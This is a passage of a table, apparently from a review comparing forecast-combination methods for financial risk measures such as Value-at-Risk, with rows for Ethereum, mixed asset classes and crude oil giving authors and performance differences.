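| Ethereum, 5% | Trucíos and Taylor | Worse by 0.013 | Worse by 0.007 | Worse by 0.022 | Not over the whole period |
| Shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, 1% | Happersberger and colleagues | Worse by 0.042 | – | Better by 0.067 | Weighted rule yes, simple average no |
| Crude oil, VaR only | Chiu and colleagues | – | – | Behind the best single method | – |
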